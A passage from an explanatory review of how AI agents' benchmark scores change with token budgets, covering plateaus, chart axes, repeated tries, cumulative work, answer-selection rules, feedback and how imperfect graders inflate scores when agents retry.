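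By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The exceptions were the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the 32 steps. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the other three benchmarks were mixed.

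Under this rule, a score can count as "still improving" because of very few late successes, especially on small benchmarks. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 runs per feedback condition, so a single success in the last doubling adds 1.7 points and produces a slope of 5.5. Two late successes are enough on Terminal-Bench, which had 430 runs per condition, and on the capture-the-flag tasks, which had 355 runs.

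The evidence that performance keeps rising is stronger for cybersecurity tasks. In its earlier study with Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the budget, up to 50 million tokens, added about the same number of points to the success rate. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve another 8% or so of the tasks. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data.

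A flat curve is also hard to interpret. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of runs with oracle feedback and 8% of runs without it used all 30 million tokens. Most failed runs ended early because the model kept giving the same answer. The flat part of the curve therefore consists mostly of runs that had already stopped, and a harness that got the model to try something new might make use of the remaining tokens. So McFadyen and colleagues treat weak gains as a result of their particular set-up that other tools or methods might change.

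Curves must also flatten as they approach 100%. For such cases, METR mentions an alternative vertical axis that counts the "nines" of reliability, −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate. A rise from 98% to 99.8% is only 1.8 points, but it cuts failures by a factor of ten, which adds one unit on this scale. When every failure is expensive, that may be worth more than a rise from 40% to 45%.

### Why another analysis finds plateaus everywhere

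*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every release period studied. The analysis comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international agreement to limit the compute used to train AI models. Such a limit would achieve less if developers could keep improving a model after training by letting it use more tokens.

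Ruiloba Portilla took models' published scores and output token counts on four tests: the AIME, Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and a test of reasoning about long documents. He sorted the results into eight bands by token count, averaged the ten best scores in each band and joined the averages with a line. He then drew a separate line for each half-year of model releases. The newer lines were higher, and the best scores generally came at larger token counts, but every line showed diminishing returns.

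The points on these lines come from different models, so the lines are not scaling curves in McFadyen and colleagues' sense. Suppose model X scores 60% with 10,000 tokens and would score 70% with 100,000. Model Y scores 50% with 100,000 and would score 60% with 1 million. If the published results are X at 10,000 and Y at 100,000, the line through them falls from 60% to 50%, even though both models would score higher with more tokens. In the analysis's one comparison of the same models at different settings, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b usually scored higher when they reasoned for longer.

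The amounts of computation are also very different. One of Ruiloba Portilla's figures for GPQA Diamond is 1.6 million output tokens for all 198 questions, or at most about 8,000 per question. AISI's agents could use 50 million tokens on a single capture-the-flag task. That total includes input, but the gap is still enormous. An agent can also run a command and see whether it worked, while a model answering questions has only its own reasoning to go on.

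Both studies used Humanity's Last Exam, and their results on it largely agree. Without feedback, scores for five of the six models McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.

The evidence for plateaus therefore covers only models that answer each question once, since Ruiloba Portilla notes that his data leaves out repeated sampling. He also suggests that, if the trend holds, the compute used to train a model limits how much extra tokens can raise its score. AISI found no such limit on the capture-the-flag tasks within the budgets it tested. The age of the models may also matter, since Tillman finds that only some recent ones keep improving when given more compute per task than they used in training.

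### Turning a slope into a score

Some researchers reduce the curve to one number so they can rank models by how well they use extra tokens. A common method divides the change in accuracy by the change in tokens for every pair of points on the curve, then averages the results. In *ARISE*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out two faults in this average slope.

Scoring a model by its slope, the change in accuracy per 1,000 extra tokens, has two faults. First, the slope can favor the less efficient model when accuracy falls. Suppose two models both drop from 60% to 50%, one after using 1,000 extra tokens and the other after using 10,000. Their slopes are −10 and −1 points per 1,000 tokens, so the model that used ten times as many extra tokens for the same drop gets the better score. Second, the slope is based on average accuracy, so it doesn't show how many answers went from right to wrong.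 If extra tokens fix 15 answers out of 100 and spoil 5, the slope is the same as if they had fixed 10 and spoiled none.

The slope per token also depends on the range of budgets tested. If a model gains 10 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and 10 more between 10 million and 100 million, its slope per token is ten times smaller in the upper range. McFadyen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

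Yin and colleagues propose an alternative, also called ARISE, that follows each question as the token count rises from one level to the next. If a model's answer goes from wrong to right, its score rises by the old token count divided by the new one. If the answer goes from right to wrong, the score falls by the new count divided by the old. When tokens double, each fixed answer adds 0.5 and each spoiled one subtracts 2. The model that fixed 15 answers and spoiled 5 would score 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 in total, or −0.025 per question, while the one that fixed 10 and spoiled none would score +0.05 per question.

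The average slope and the ARISE score can differ sharply. On the AIME, gpt-oss-20b had a positive average slope but an ARISE score of −0.40. Yin and colleagues also altered real results by turning 10% of the correct answers into wrong ones at the next level. This lowered the ARISE score by 27% but changed the average slope by only 3.5%.

But the heavy penalty can make random variation look like harm from longer reasoning. If a model gets a question right half the time, however many tokens it uses, then when tokens double, the answer has a one-in-four chance of going from wrong to right, which adds 0.5, and a one-in-four chance of the reverse, which subtracts 2. The expected score is −0.375 even though the model's ability hasn't changed. Yin and colleagues run each question three to ten times per level and average the results, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A negative ARISE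 score is a reason to look at individual questions, but on its own it is weak evidence that longer reasoning made a model worse.

### What goes on the horizontal axis

Most of these charts use a logarithmic axis, as OpenAI's chart for o1 did. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by Ord, argues that this makes progress look more impressive than it is. A straight line on such a chart means that each additional point requires multiplying the budget by a fixed factor. On an ordinary axis, the same line would flatten as the budget grew.

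The essay also compares o1's curve with results from *Large Language Monkeys*, where a model tried each problem many times. Those curves also look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%, so a straight line doesn't show whether a model is reasoning better or just retrying. The logarithmic axis is still useful, because on an ordinary axis running to 50 million tokens, every budget below 1 million would be squeezed into the first fiftieth of the chart.

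To compare two models, readers also need curves that cover some of the same budgets. On OpenAI's ARC-AGI chart, the o3 run with the least compute used more than ten times as much as the low-compute version of o1, and the run with the most used more than 1,000 times as much. The best score rose from 32% to 88% within months, but the chart doesn't show how much of that came from a better model and how much from more compute. The essay asks developers to test old and new models at overlapping budgets and to add lines for brute-force and human performance. If the curve has only moved to the left, the new model gets the same results with less compute, by a constant factor. A higher plateau or a steeper slope would be more impressive.

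Plotting scores against total tokens makes long runs appear to slow down. In the earlier example of an agent that rereads its growing record at each of 60 turns, the last 30 turns account for about three-quarters of the tokens it reads. If the agent makes equal progress at every turn, the second half of its progress is spread over three-quarters of the token count. Counting only output tokens would remove this effect, but would also leave out most of the text the model processes.

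Dollar cost falls somewhere in between, because providers charge less for cached input, which they have stored from an earlier call. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied agents on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published research. It counted cached tokens in full and found that token use and dollar cost had different relationships with accuracy. Measuring time can change the comparison again. On *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a test of financial research, gpt-6.1-terra ranked second to gpt-6.1-sol while using about half as many tokens and a third as much time.

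*Report2Alpha-Bench* also found that deepseek-v4.1-flash used 2.7 times as many tokens as gpt-6.1-sol but scored less than half as high. It concludes that using more tokens does not mean doing better research. This is true across models, but as with Ruiloba Portilla's lines, it does not show whether any one model would do better with a larger budget.

An axis can show either the token limit or the number of tokens agents used, and the two may differ widely. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and just under $60 at most. METR also distinguishes a fixed limit for each task from an average that the agent can distribute as it likes. Suppose an agent has 100 million tokens for 100 tasks. A fixed limit gives it 1 million for each. If it can divide the tokens itself and uses only 200,000 on each of 90 easy tasks, it has 8.2 million for each of the 10 hard ones.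 The average is the same, but the agent may solve more of the hard tasks.

AISI and Irregular also plotted the cost per success (equivalent to cost-of-pass) against the budget. On difficult tasks, this cost fell at first as more runs became long enough to succeed, then rose because the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants the work done cheaply, but it may be well below the budget needed to measure the most a model can do.

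Greenblatt prefers to plot cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose an older model can do one-hour tasks and a newer one can do ten-hour tasks, both at a tenth of the human cost. On an axis in dollars, the newer model appears to need ten times the spending. On Greenblatt's axis, it does better at the same relative cost, so it appears directly above the older one. To draw this chart, a tester has to estimate the human cost of every task, and any error moves the points sideways.

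## Why scores rise as the budget grows

Even a carefully measured curve doesn't show why scores rise with the budget. Some tasks take more tokens than others, so a larger budget covers more of them. An agent that keeps trying will sometimes succeed by chance. It can also build on its earlier work during a long run. Each of these can produce the same steep curve, and all three can happen on one benchmark, but they have different implications for someone deciding whether to pay for a longer run.

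### Tasks that need different amounts of work

Suppose an agent can solve all 100 tasks on a benchmark if it can use enough tokens on each one. The number required ranges from 100,000 to 1 billion and is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so 25 tasks need between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, 25 more need between 1 million and 10 million, and so on. Each tenfold increase in the budget then adds 25 points without any luck involved, and the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. A tester who stops at 1 million tokens per task reports a score of 25%, even though the agent could solve every task with a larger budget.

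AISI studied 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, comparing the time a skilled person would need for each with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The relationship was roughly a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Because this pattern holds even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI concludes that the tasks themselves require a minimum number of tokens and that wasteful agents don't fully explain the increase.

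AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures are rougher than the fitted law. Even with an exponent of 1, a 40-hour week would need only 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute, while the rule of thumb implies roughly a million times as many.

How long a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to how hard agents find it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's time-horizon data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. A model therefore progresses from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

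This may help explain why task length can grow much faster than the token budget, as Ord noticed in his exchange with Greenblatt. If tokens needed were proportional to human time, doubling the budget would double the length of task a model could do. Ord estimated by eye that some models' curves start with a slope of 5 or more, so doubling the compute multiplies the task length by at least 32. A model with just enough budget for 2-minute tasks may be close to managing 30-minute ones.

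*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared models with strong human solvers on a public collection of problems that combine maths and programming. As the problems got harder, tokens per correct answer grew more slowly than human solving time, but the models' chance of answering correctly fell exponentially. The models were limited mainly by reliability, a weakness that repeated tries can hide.

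### Repeated tries

If an agent has a chance p of solving a task on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the agent has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and a 63% chance in 100, even though it gets no better at the task from one try to the next.

For a single task, the chance of success rises fairly quickly, from 10% to 90% with about 22 times as many tries. A whole benchmark's score can keep rising for much longer because its tasks have different values of p. If each try uses 10,000 tokens and p ranges from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, again spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average number of tokens needed for a success ranges from 100,000 to 1 billion. Between 1 million and 100 million tokens, each tenfold increase in the budget then adds about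 25 points, just as it did when every task needed a fixed amount of work. AISI's finding that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points on cybersecurity tasks therefore fits either explanation.

Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) give the explanation based on repeated tries in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had models produce up to 10,000 independent answers to each maths or programming problem, and counted a problem as solved if at least one answer was correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

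Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of competition maths problems with one try at each and 57% with 10,000. If it had had the same 0.27% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them in 10,000 tries, so its chances must have varied enormously between problems.

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula often fits the share solved, c, after k tries:

c ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b))

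Here a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. With a = 2.3 and b = 0.3, for example, the score is 10% after one try, 32% after 10, 56% after 100 and 75% after 1,000. These scores form an almost straight line when the number of tries is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The fit was rougher on some tasks, especially formal proofs.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this slow improvement is odd, because on any single problem the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, much faster than the formula implies. They confirmed this on each of 128 maths problems. The overall curve is slow because it averages over problems of very different difficulty. After 100 tries, an agent has almost certainly solved a problem on which it has a 10% chance per try, but it has a 99% chance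 of not having solved one on which its chance is 0.01%. At any budget, most of the remaining failures are on problems where the chance per try is too small for the agent to be likely to succeed in that many tries.

They also proved that the overall curve follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems with success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, and that the converse holds under mild conditions. With b = 0.3, about half as many problems have a success chance below 0.1% as below 1%. The curve's slope therefore depends on the mix of problems as well as on the model, so a different selection of tasks could make the same model's curve steeper or flatter.

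Testers can use the same idea to predict results at large budgets from results at small ones, which AISI lists as an open question. A tester estimates the success chance on each problem from a modest number of tries, fits a distribution to those chances and calculates the score for any larger number of tries. On simulated data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of extrapolating the curve, or with the same error using 100 to 10,000 times less compute. It works only if tries are independent and the fitted distribution is accurate for problems that the model never solved in the sample. The model may be unable to solve some of those with any number of tries. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, all eight Pythia models scored zero even with 10,000 tries per problem.

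### Work that builds on itself

An agent that can keep its completed work needs far fewer tokens than one that has to start again after each failure. Suppose a job has ten steps, and each try at a step uses 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time. If the agent notices when a step fails and redoes only that step, the job takes an average of 20 tries, or 2 million tokens. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs ten successes in a row, which takes an average of 2,046 tries, or about 205 million tokens.

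*MirrorCode*, which the research group Epoch AI built with METR and launched in June 2026, is the most ambitious test of such work so far. An agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its version against visible tests any number of times. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests so that an agent can't succeed by copying expected outputs into a table. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

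Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week and $150 an hour, the rate METR used for the NanoGPT speedrun, the engineer would cost $12,000 to $102,000, so the agent cost roughly 0.25% to 2% as much. Fresh starts and luck can't plausibly explain a working program of this size. The result also fits Greenblatt's argument that agents often use more tokens because they are doing larger tasks, at a small fraction of the human cost. However, even the best versions of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests.

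Another run took 19 days and cost $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch, solving 56% of tasks to GPT-5.5's 44%, and that no model completed any of the largest programs. Even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Pass-or-fail scores can therefore stay flat for a long time while a model makes progress on a task.

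The target programs are public, so models may have seen the original code in training. But the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they did seem to remember. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, although it can't rule out some contribution.

Returns can also fall when an agent builds on its earlier work. *ProgramGym* (2026) used a similar program-rebuilding benchmark to test an agent that revised its program in rounds. The agent passed 43% of the tests after one round, 54% after three and 56% after five. All three versions used fewer tokens than a closely related model working in one long session with Claude Code, a standard coding harness, so how an agent organises its work matters as well as how much it does.

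In other settings, agents don't reliably build on experience. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models that repeatedly played the board game *Earthborne Rangers* showed little sign of learning from earlier games. *EdgeBench* (2026) cites a comparison on a long coding contest in which agents levelled off while strong human competitors kept improving. Software may also be unusually easy to divide up. One commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects weaker results on projects that would be hard to delegate to a huge team whose members each know little about the whole.

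### Telling the causes apart

One test is to run the same task many times and record how many tries each run needs to succeed. If the tries are independent and each has a small chance of success, the standard deviation of that number is about as large as its average. When runs build on earlier steps, the standard deviation is smaller relative to the average. In the ten-step job, the average is 20 tries and the standard deviation is only about 4.5.

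Another test is the comparison that McFadyen and colleagues made between one long run and ten short ones. If success comes from quick independent tries, the short runs should pull ahead at a small total budget. If the task needs sustained work, they should pull ahead late or never. The five benchmarks differ greatly:

| Benchmark | Total tokens at which ten short runs pull ahead | One long run at the largest budget | Ten short runs at the largest budget |
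|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | about 23,000 | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 219,000 | 42% | 61% |
| Terminal-Bench | 5–10 million | 66% | 72% |
| FrontierMath | 9–10 million | 63% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23–30 million | 67% | 70% |

Fresh tries matter most on the two benchmarks where models answer questions without tools. On SWE-Bench Pro, each of the ten runs needed at least 2.3 million tokens before dividing the budget paid off, which suggests that many repairs take sustained work. (The HealthBench figures treat an answer as a success if it scores above the median.)

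On all five benchmarks, newer models benefited less from fresh tries. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, even at the largest budget. With only six models and 12 FrontierMath problems, the size of the trend is uncertain, but the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that recent models' rising scores are mostly luck.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

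A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks that older ones couldn't, because it succeeds more often on the same tasks, or because it uses fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. A model's reach is the share of tasks it solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes most one-off successes. Its reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach. They measured efficiency by the output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

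They then used regressions to estimate how each quantity changes from older to newer models, accounting for task difficulty. In the table, positive numbers in the reach and reliability columns are improvements, as are negative numbers in the token column, which mean fewer tokens per solution. The columns have different units, so numbers are not comparable across them. "n.s." marks effects that were not statistically significant.

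| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens per solution | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +0.488 | −0.599 | +0.218 |
| Terminal-Bench | +0.248 | −0.174 | +0.146 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.035 | −0.092 | +0.102 |
| FrontierMath | +0.631 | −0.165 (n.s.) | +0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.188 | +0.030 (n.s.) | +0.223 |
| HealthBench | +0.097 | −0.294 | +0.009 (n.s.) |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models gain mainly through reach and reliability. Efficiency results were similar on four benchmarks when the comparison covered only tasks that every model could solve, which suggests that newer models don't look inefficient merely because they attempt harder tasks.

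The gains in reach came mostly on harder tasks in the capture-the-flag suite, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. This is partly because the method defines a hard task as one that most of the tested models rarely solve, so any task that only the newest models can solve counts as hard.

METR also sees some reason to think that new models make certain scores possible that earlier ones could hardly have reached with any budget. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison across models is consistent with this, since larger models gained more per token on harder, longer tasks and smaller models gained more on easier ones. But AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, and average scores hide these declines.

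### When more tokens add nothing or do harm

*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 150 tasks that required sorting scattered records, such as meeting notes and design proposals, into folders. It also tested three ways of using more compute on one system, GPT-5.6 Terra in the Codex harness. Setting the model to reason harder changed its score by −1.0 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7). Combining three runs by majority vote added 0.5 points. Using the answer key to choose the best of three runs for each task added 4.5 points.

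The result for harder reasoning is weak evidence of a plateau because that setting used only 12% more tokens. Even on a curve that rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase, 12% more tokens would add only half a point, well within the confidence interval. The voting result is more informative because voting used three times as many tokens. It is also plausible that more work wouldn't help in the design tasks, because the records never include the group that owns each proposal, so an agent has to guess it from the content and can't confirm the guess.

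Longer reasoning can lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports five sets of tasks designed to find conditions in which this happens. It counted a decline only if accuracy changed by more than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, models stayed highly accurate as they reasoned for longer, so ordinary benchmarks may miss the problem. Because the five sets of tasks were chosen to expose the problem, they can't show how common it is.

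*Beyond Success Rate* is the main evidence that attacking and defending computer systems respond differently to extra budget. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer took completed runs and recalculated each score as if the agent had failed whenever a task cost more than $0.80. Most runs had a cap of $2.10, which gives these comparisons:

| Model | Cybench (offence), $0.80 cap | Cybench, full run | BOTS v1 (defence), $0.80 cap | BOTS v1, full run |
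|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash gained much more on offence, but GPT-5.5 gained more on defence. Much of this difference reflects how close each model's scores already were to 100%. Spending above $0.80 closed about 42% of Opus 4.8's gap to 100% on offence and 30% on defence. For GPT-5.5, it closed about 30% and 27%. On this measure, only DeepSeek v4 Flash shows a large difference between offence and defence.

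When the study doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap on defence to $4.20, the score rose by only 0.9 points. But the run with the higher cap cost less in total ($39.29 compared with $43.50), so it hardly tested the effect of more spending. Some attempts in both runs also hit a separate limit of 250 messages. Familiarity with the test is another complication, because GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the defensive points from the questions alone, without any tools, and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. About half of the benchmark may therefore not require an investigation. Together, these problems make the evidence that defence scales poorly much weaker than the headline contrast suggests.

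### Does checkable work scale best?

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in code, cybersecurity and maths. This makes sense because an agent can redo just the failed step of a ten-step job if it notices the failure, and repeated tries are useful only if someone can pick out the one that worked.

MirrorCode lets agents test their programs constantly, and they make progress for days. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit layout benchmark, GPT-series agents spent more effort on larger designs, which gave them room for longer cycles of designing and checking. Their scores declined less as designs grew than those of open-weight agents. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 34.5 million.

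Other results don't fit so well. Models can run code on SWE-Bench Pro, yet they gained almost nothing there from budgets above the usual range. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gained from larger budgets even without tools or feedback.

McFadyen and colleagues tested the idea more directly by giving models external feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback did not significantly affect eventual success on Terminal-Bench or FrontierMath, where models could already run code to test their ideas.

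It was also not significant on HealthBench, where the lack of a check is supposed to explain the flat curve. Even when the harness gave models the score of every answer, a much larger budget added only about half a point. A check can show that an answer needs work, but the agent must still be able to produce a better one.

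## Retries, feedback and grader error

An agent may produce the right answer among several without being able to identify it. If the benchmark picks it out using the answer key, the score can rise with the token budget even though nobody has cheated and the agent has become hardly more useful.

### Who chooses the answer

Suppose a model answers a maths problem five times, with 17, 42, 42, 9 and 30, and the correct answer is 42. Whether it has solved the problem depends on the selection rule:

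| Rule | Answer that counts | Result | What makes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First submission | 17 | Wrong | The order of the answers |
| Last submission | 30 | Wrong | The agent, by stopping there |
| Majority vote | 42 | Right | Agreement among the answers |
| Best-of-n with a selector | Whichever the selector rates highest | Depends on the selector | A program or model without the answer key |
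| Best submission, or pass@5 | 42 | Right | The answer key |

"Best submission" applies this last rule to several answers within one run, and pass@k applies it to k independent runs. Testers usually estimate pass@k from a larger set of attempts. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate is the chance that a random choice of k attempts includes at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

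C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one success in 32 attempts, pass@5 is 5/32, or about 16%.

The rule for scoring repeated tries can matter more than which model is tested. On *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the best agent scored 24% with one try per task. Counting a task as solved if any of eight tries succeeded raised scores by about 15 points, while requiring all eight to succeed lowered them by 10 to 12. An agent at 24% would therefore score roughly 39% under the first rule and 12% to 14% under the second.

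Majority voting needs no answer key, but it fails whenever the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed thousands of answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to competition maths problems. With enough tries, the model produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems, but the majority answer was correct on only about 43%.

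A selector can do much better on some work. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 nano made eight attempts at each of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 67.0% of them. Models that compared the eight attempts without seeing the hidden tests chose a working repair for 76.4%, and a perfect choice would have reached 79.0%, the pass@8 score. A user could keep 78% of the gain from a single attempt to pass@8.

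*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tests a method in which one model proposes several actions at each turn of a run and another model chooses one. This raised pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for both agents tested. But some of the gain may come from the selectors' own skill at the tasks. The selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, score about 88% and 90% on the benchmark by themselves in public tests with another harness, and the experiment included no weaker selector.

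### What feedback adds

Oracle feedback uses the answer key during the run. McFadyen and colleagues prompted the model after each submission to refine its answer or try a different approach. In their experiment, oracle feedback raised the gain from repeated submission on Humanity's Last Exam from 9.3 to 25.2 points. The effect on SWE-Bench Pro was much smaller.

The published ratios imply that models answered about 24% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions correctly on their first submission. They reached about 50% with feedback and 33% without it, so about 16 points of the 25-point gain depended on telling the model when it was wrong. The other 9 points also relied on the answer key, because even without feedback the scoring gave credit for any correct submission. For the same reason, solve rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last submission counted.

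Feedback seems to help on Humanity's Last Exam mainly by keeping the model going. Without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer. Models needed 12 or 13 submissions per question to get 90% of the gain, compared with three or four on SWE-Bench Pro. Having that many attempts, with feedback after each, can itself raise a score. The experiment left out multiple-choice questions for this reason, since a model given five options could find the right one by its fifth submission through elimination alone.

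On Terminal-Bench, feedback mostly reduced the number of submissions models needed and did not significantly change their eventual success. Models reached 90% of the gain by their fifth submission with feedback and by their fourteenth without it.

### Ten runs instead of one

Splitting a fixed token budget into ten runs and counting any success also relies on the answer key. This raised scores most on HealthBench (28 points) and Humanity's Last Exam (19 points), where a user would have the least help in choosing among the runs. It raised scores on FrontierMath by only 3 points.

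McFadyen and colleagues checked whether grading mistakes could explain the two large gains, since a model grades both benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, they compared the grader with two stronger models and found that it had accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, or 0.05%. At that rate, the grader has a 4.9% chance of accepting at least one of 100 wrong answers. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore probably comes from correct answers, though a user would still have to find them.

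The HealthBench result is more doubtful. The grader scored 17% of the checked answers more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average. That is true of a mean, but the any-attempt rule keeps the highest score and so favours answers that the grader overrated. The pass mark was 0.38, so an answer that deserved 0.20 would pass about 17% of the time through grading error alone. With ten such answers, the chance of at least one passing would be 84% if the errors were independent. Errors on the same question tend to repeat, which makes the real effect smaller, but some of the 28 points may well be noise.

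### The arithmetic of an imperfect grader

A grader's small error rate becomes important when an agent can try many times. Suppose a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, and the agent retries until the grader accepts an answer. An agent that can't solve the task at all still has a 1% chance of passing on each try, which gives it a 63% chance of passing within 100 independent tries.

Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of being right on each try. Of 10,000 tries, 200 are right, and the grader accepts them all. It also accepts 1% of the 9,800 wrong ones, or 98. About a third of the accepted answers (98 of 298) are wrong, however many tries the agent makes.

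Iyengar gives an exact formula for this process. If p is the chance that a try is right and f is the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, the chance that a try is accepted is s = p + f(1 − p). The chance of ending up with a right answer after N tries is then

(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that the grader accepts anything, and p / s is the share of accepted answers that are right. More tries bring the second factor close to 1 but leave p / s unchanged, so p / s is a ceiling. With p = 2% and f = 1%, the results are:

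| Tries | Benchmark reports a pass | At least one answer is right | User receives a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% | 18% |
| 100 | 95% | 87% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 67% |

Grader error can distort results more when a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent with the same grader has a 50% chance per try of solving each of 50 tasks and no chance of solving another 50. After ten tries per task, the expected score is 55%, and about 49 of the accepted answers are right. After 100 tries per task, the expected score is 82%, but the number of right answers has hardly changed. Nearly all of the 27-point rise comes from wrong answers that the grader accepted.

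### "Inference Scaling fLaws"

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first careful statement of this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, originally released as *Inference Scaling FLaws*. They argue that if a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, retrying can't raise accuracy above a certain maximum, however much compute is used. A weak model therefore can't catch up with a strong one by retrying if the strong model is right more often on one try than the weak model is on its accepted answers.

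One study had models write at least 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval. It used the benchmark's original tests to accept or reject programs, then checked the accepted ones with a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. Even with an unlimited budget, several models couldn't have matched a single try by GPT-4o. If the original tests had also been used for scoring, as they are when a benchmark lets models retry against its own grader, every accepted program would have counted as correct and the gap would have been hidden.

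Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty, since hidden bugs can do harm. With a penalty of 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models shown, even with free compute. In the earlier example, where a third of accepted answers are wrong, the same penalty would make each accepted answer worth about 0.67 − 4 × 0.33 = −0.65 on average, so not using the agent would be better.

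The study covers short problems, models from 2024 and earlier, and tests written by people. Poor tests on some problems account for most of the effect. The best number of tries varied a lot between models, because the share of wrong programs rose faster with more tries for some than for others. Any task with an imperfect checker has a ceiling, but its height has to be measured each time.

### What newer work adds

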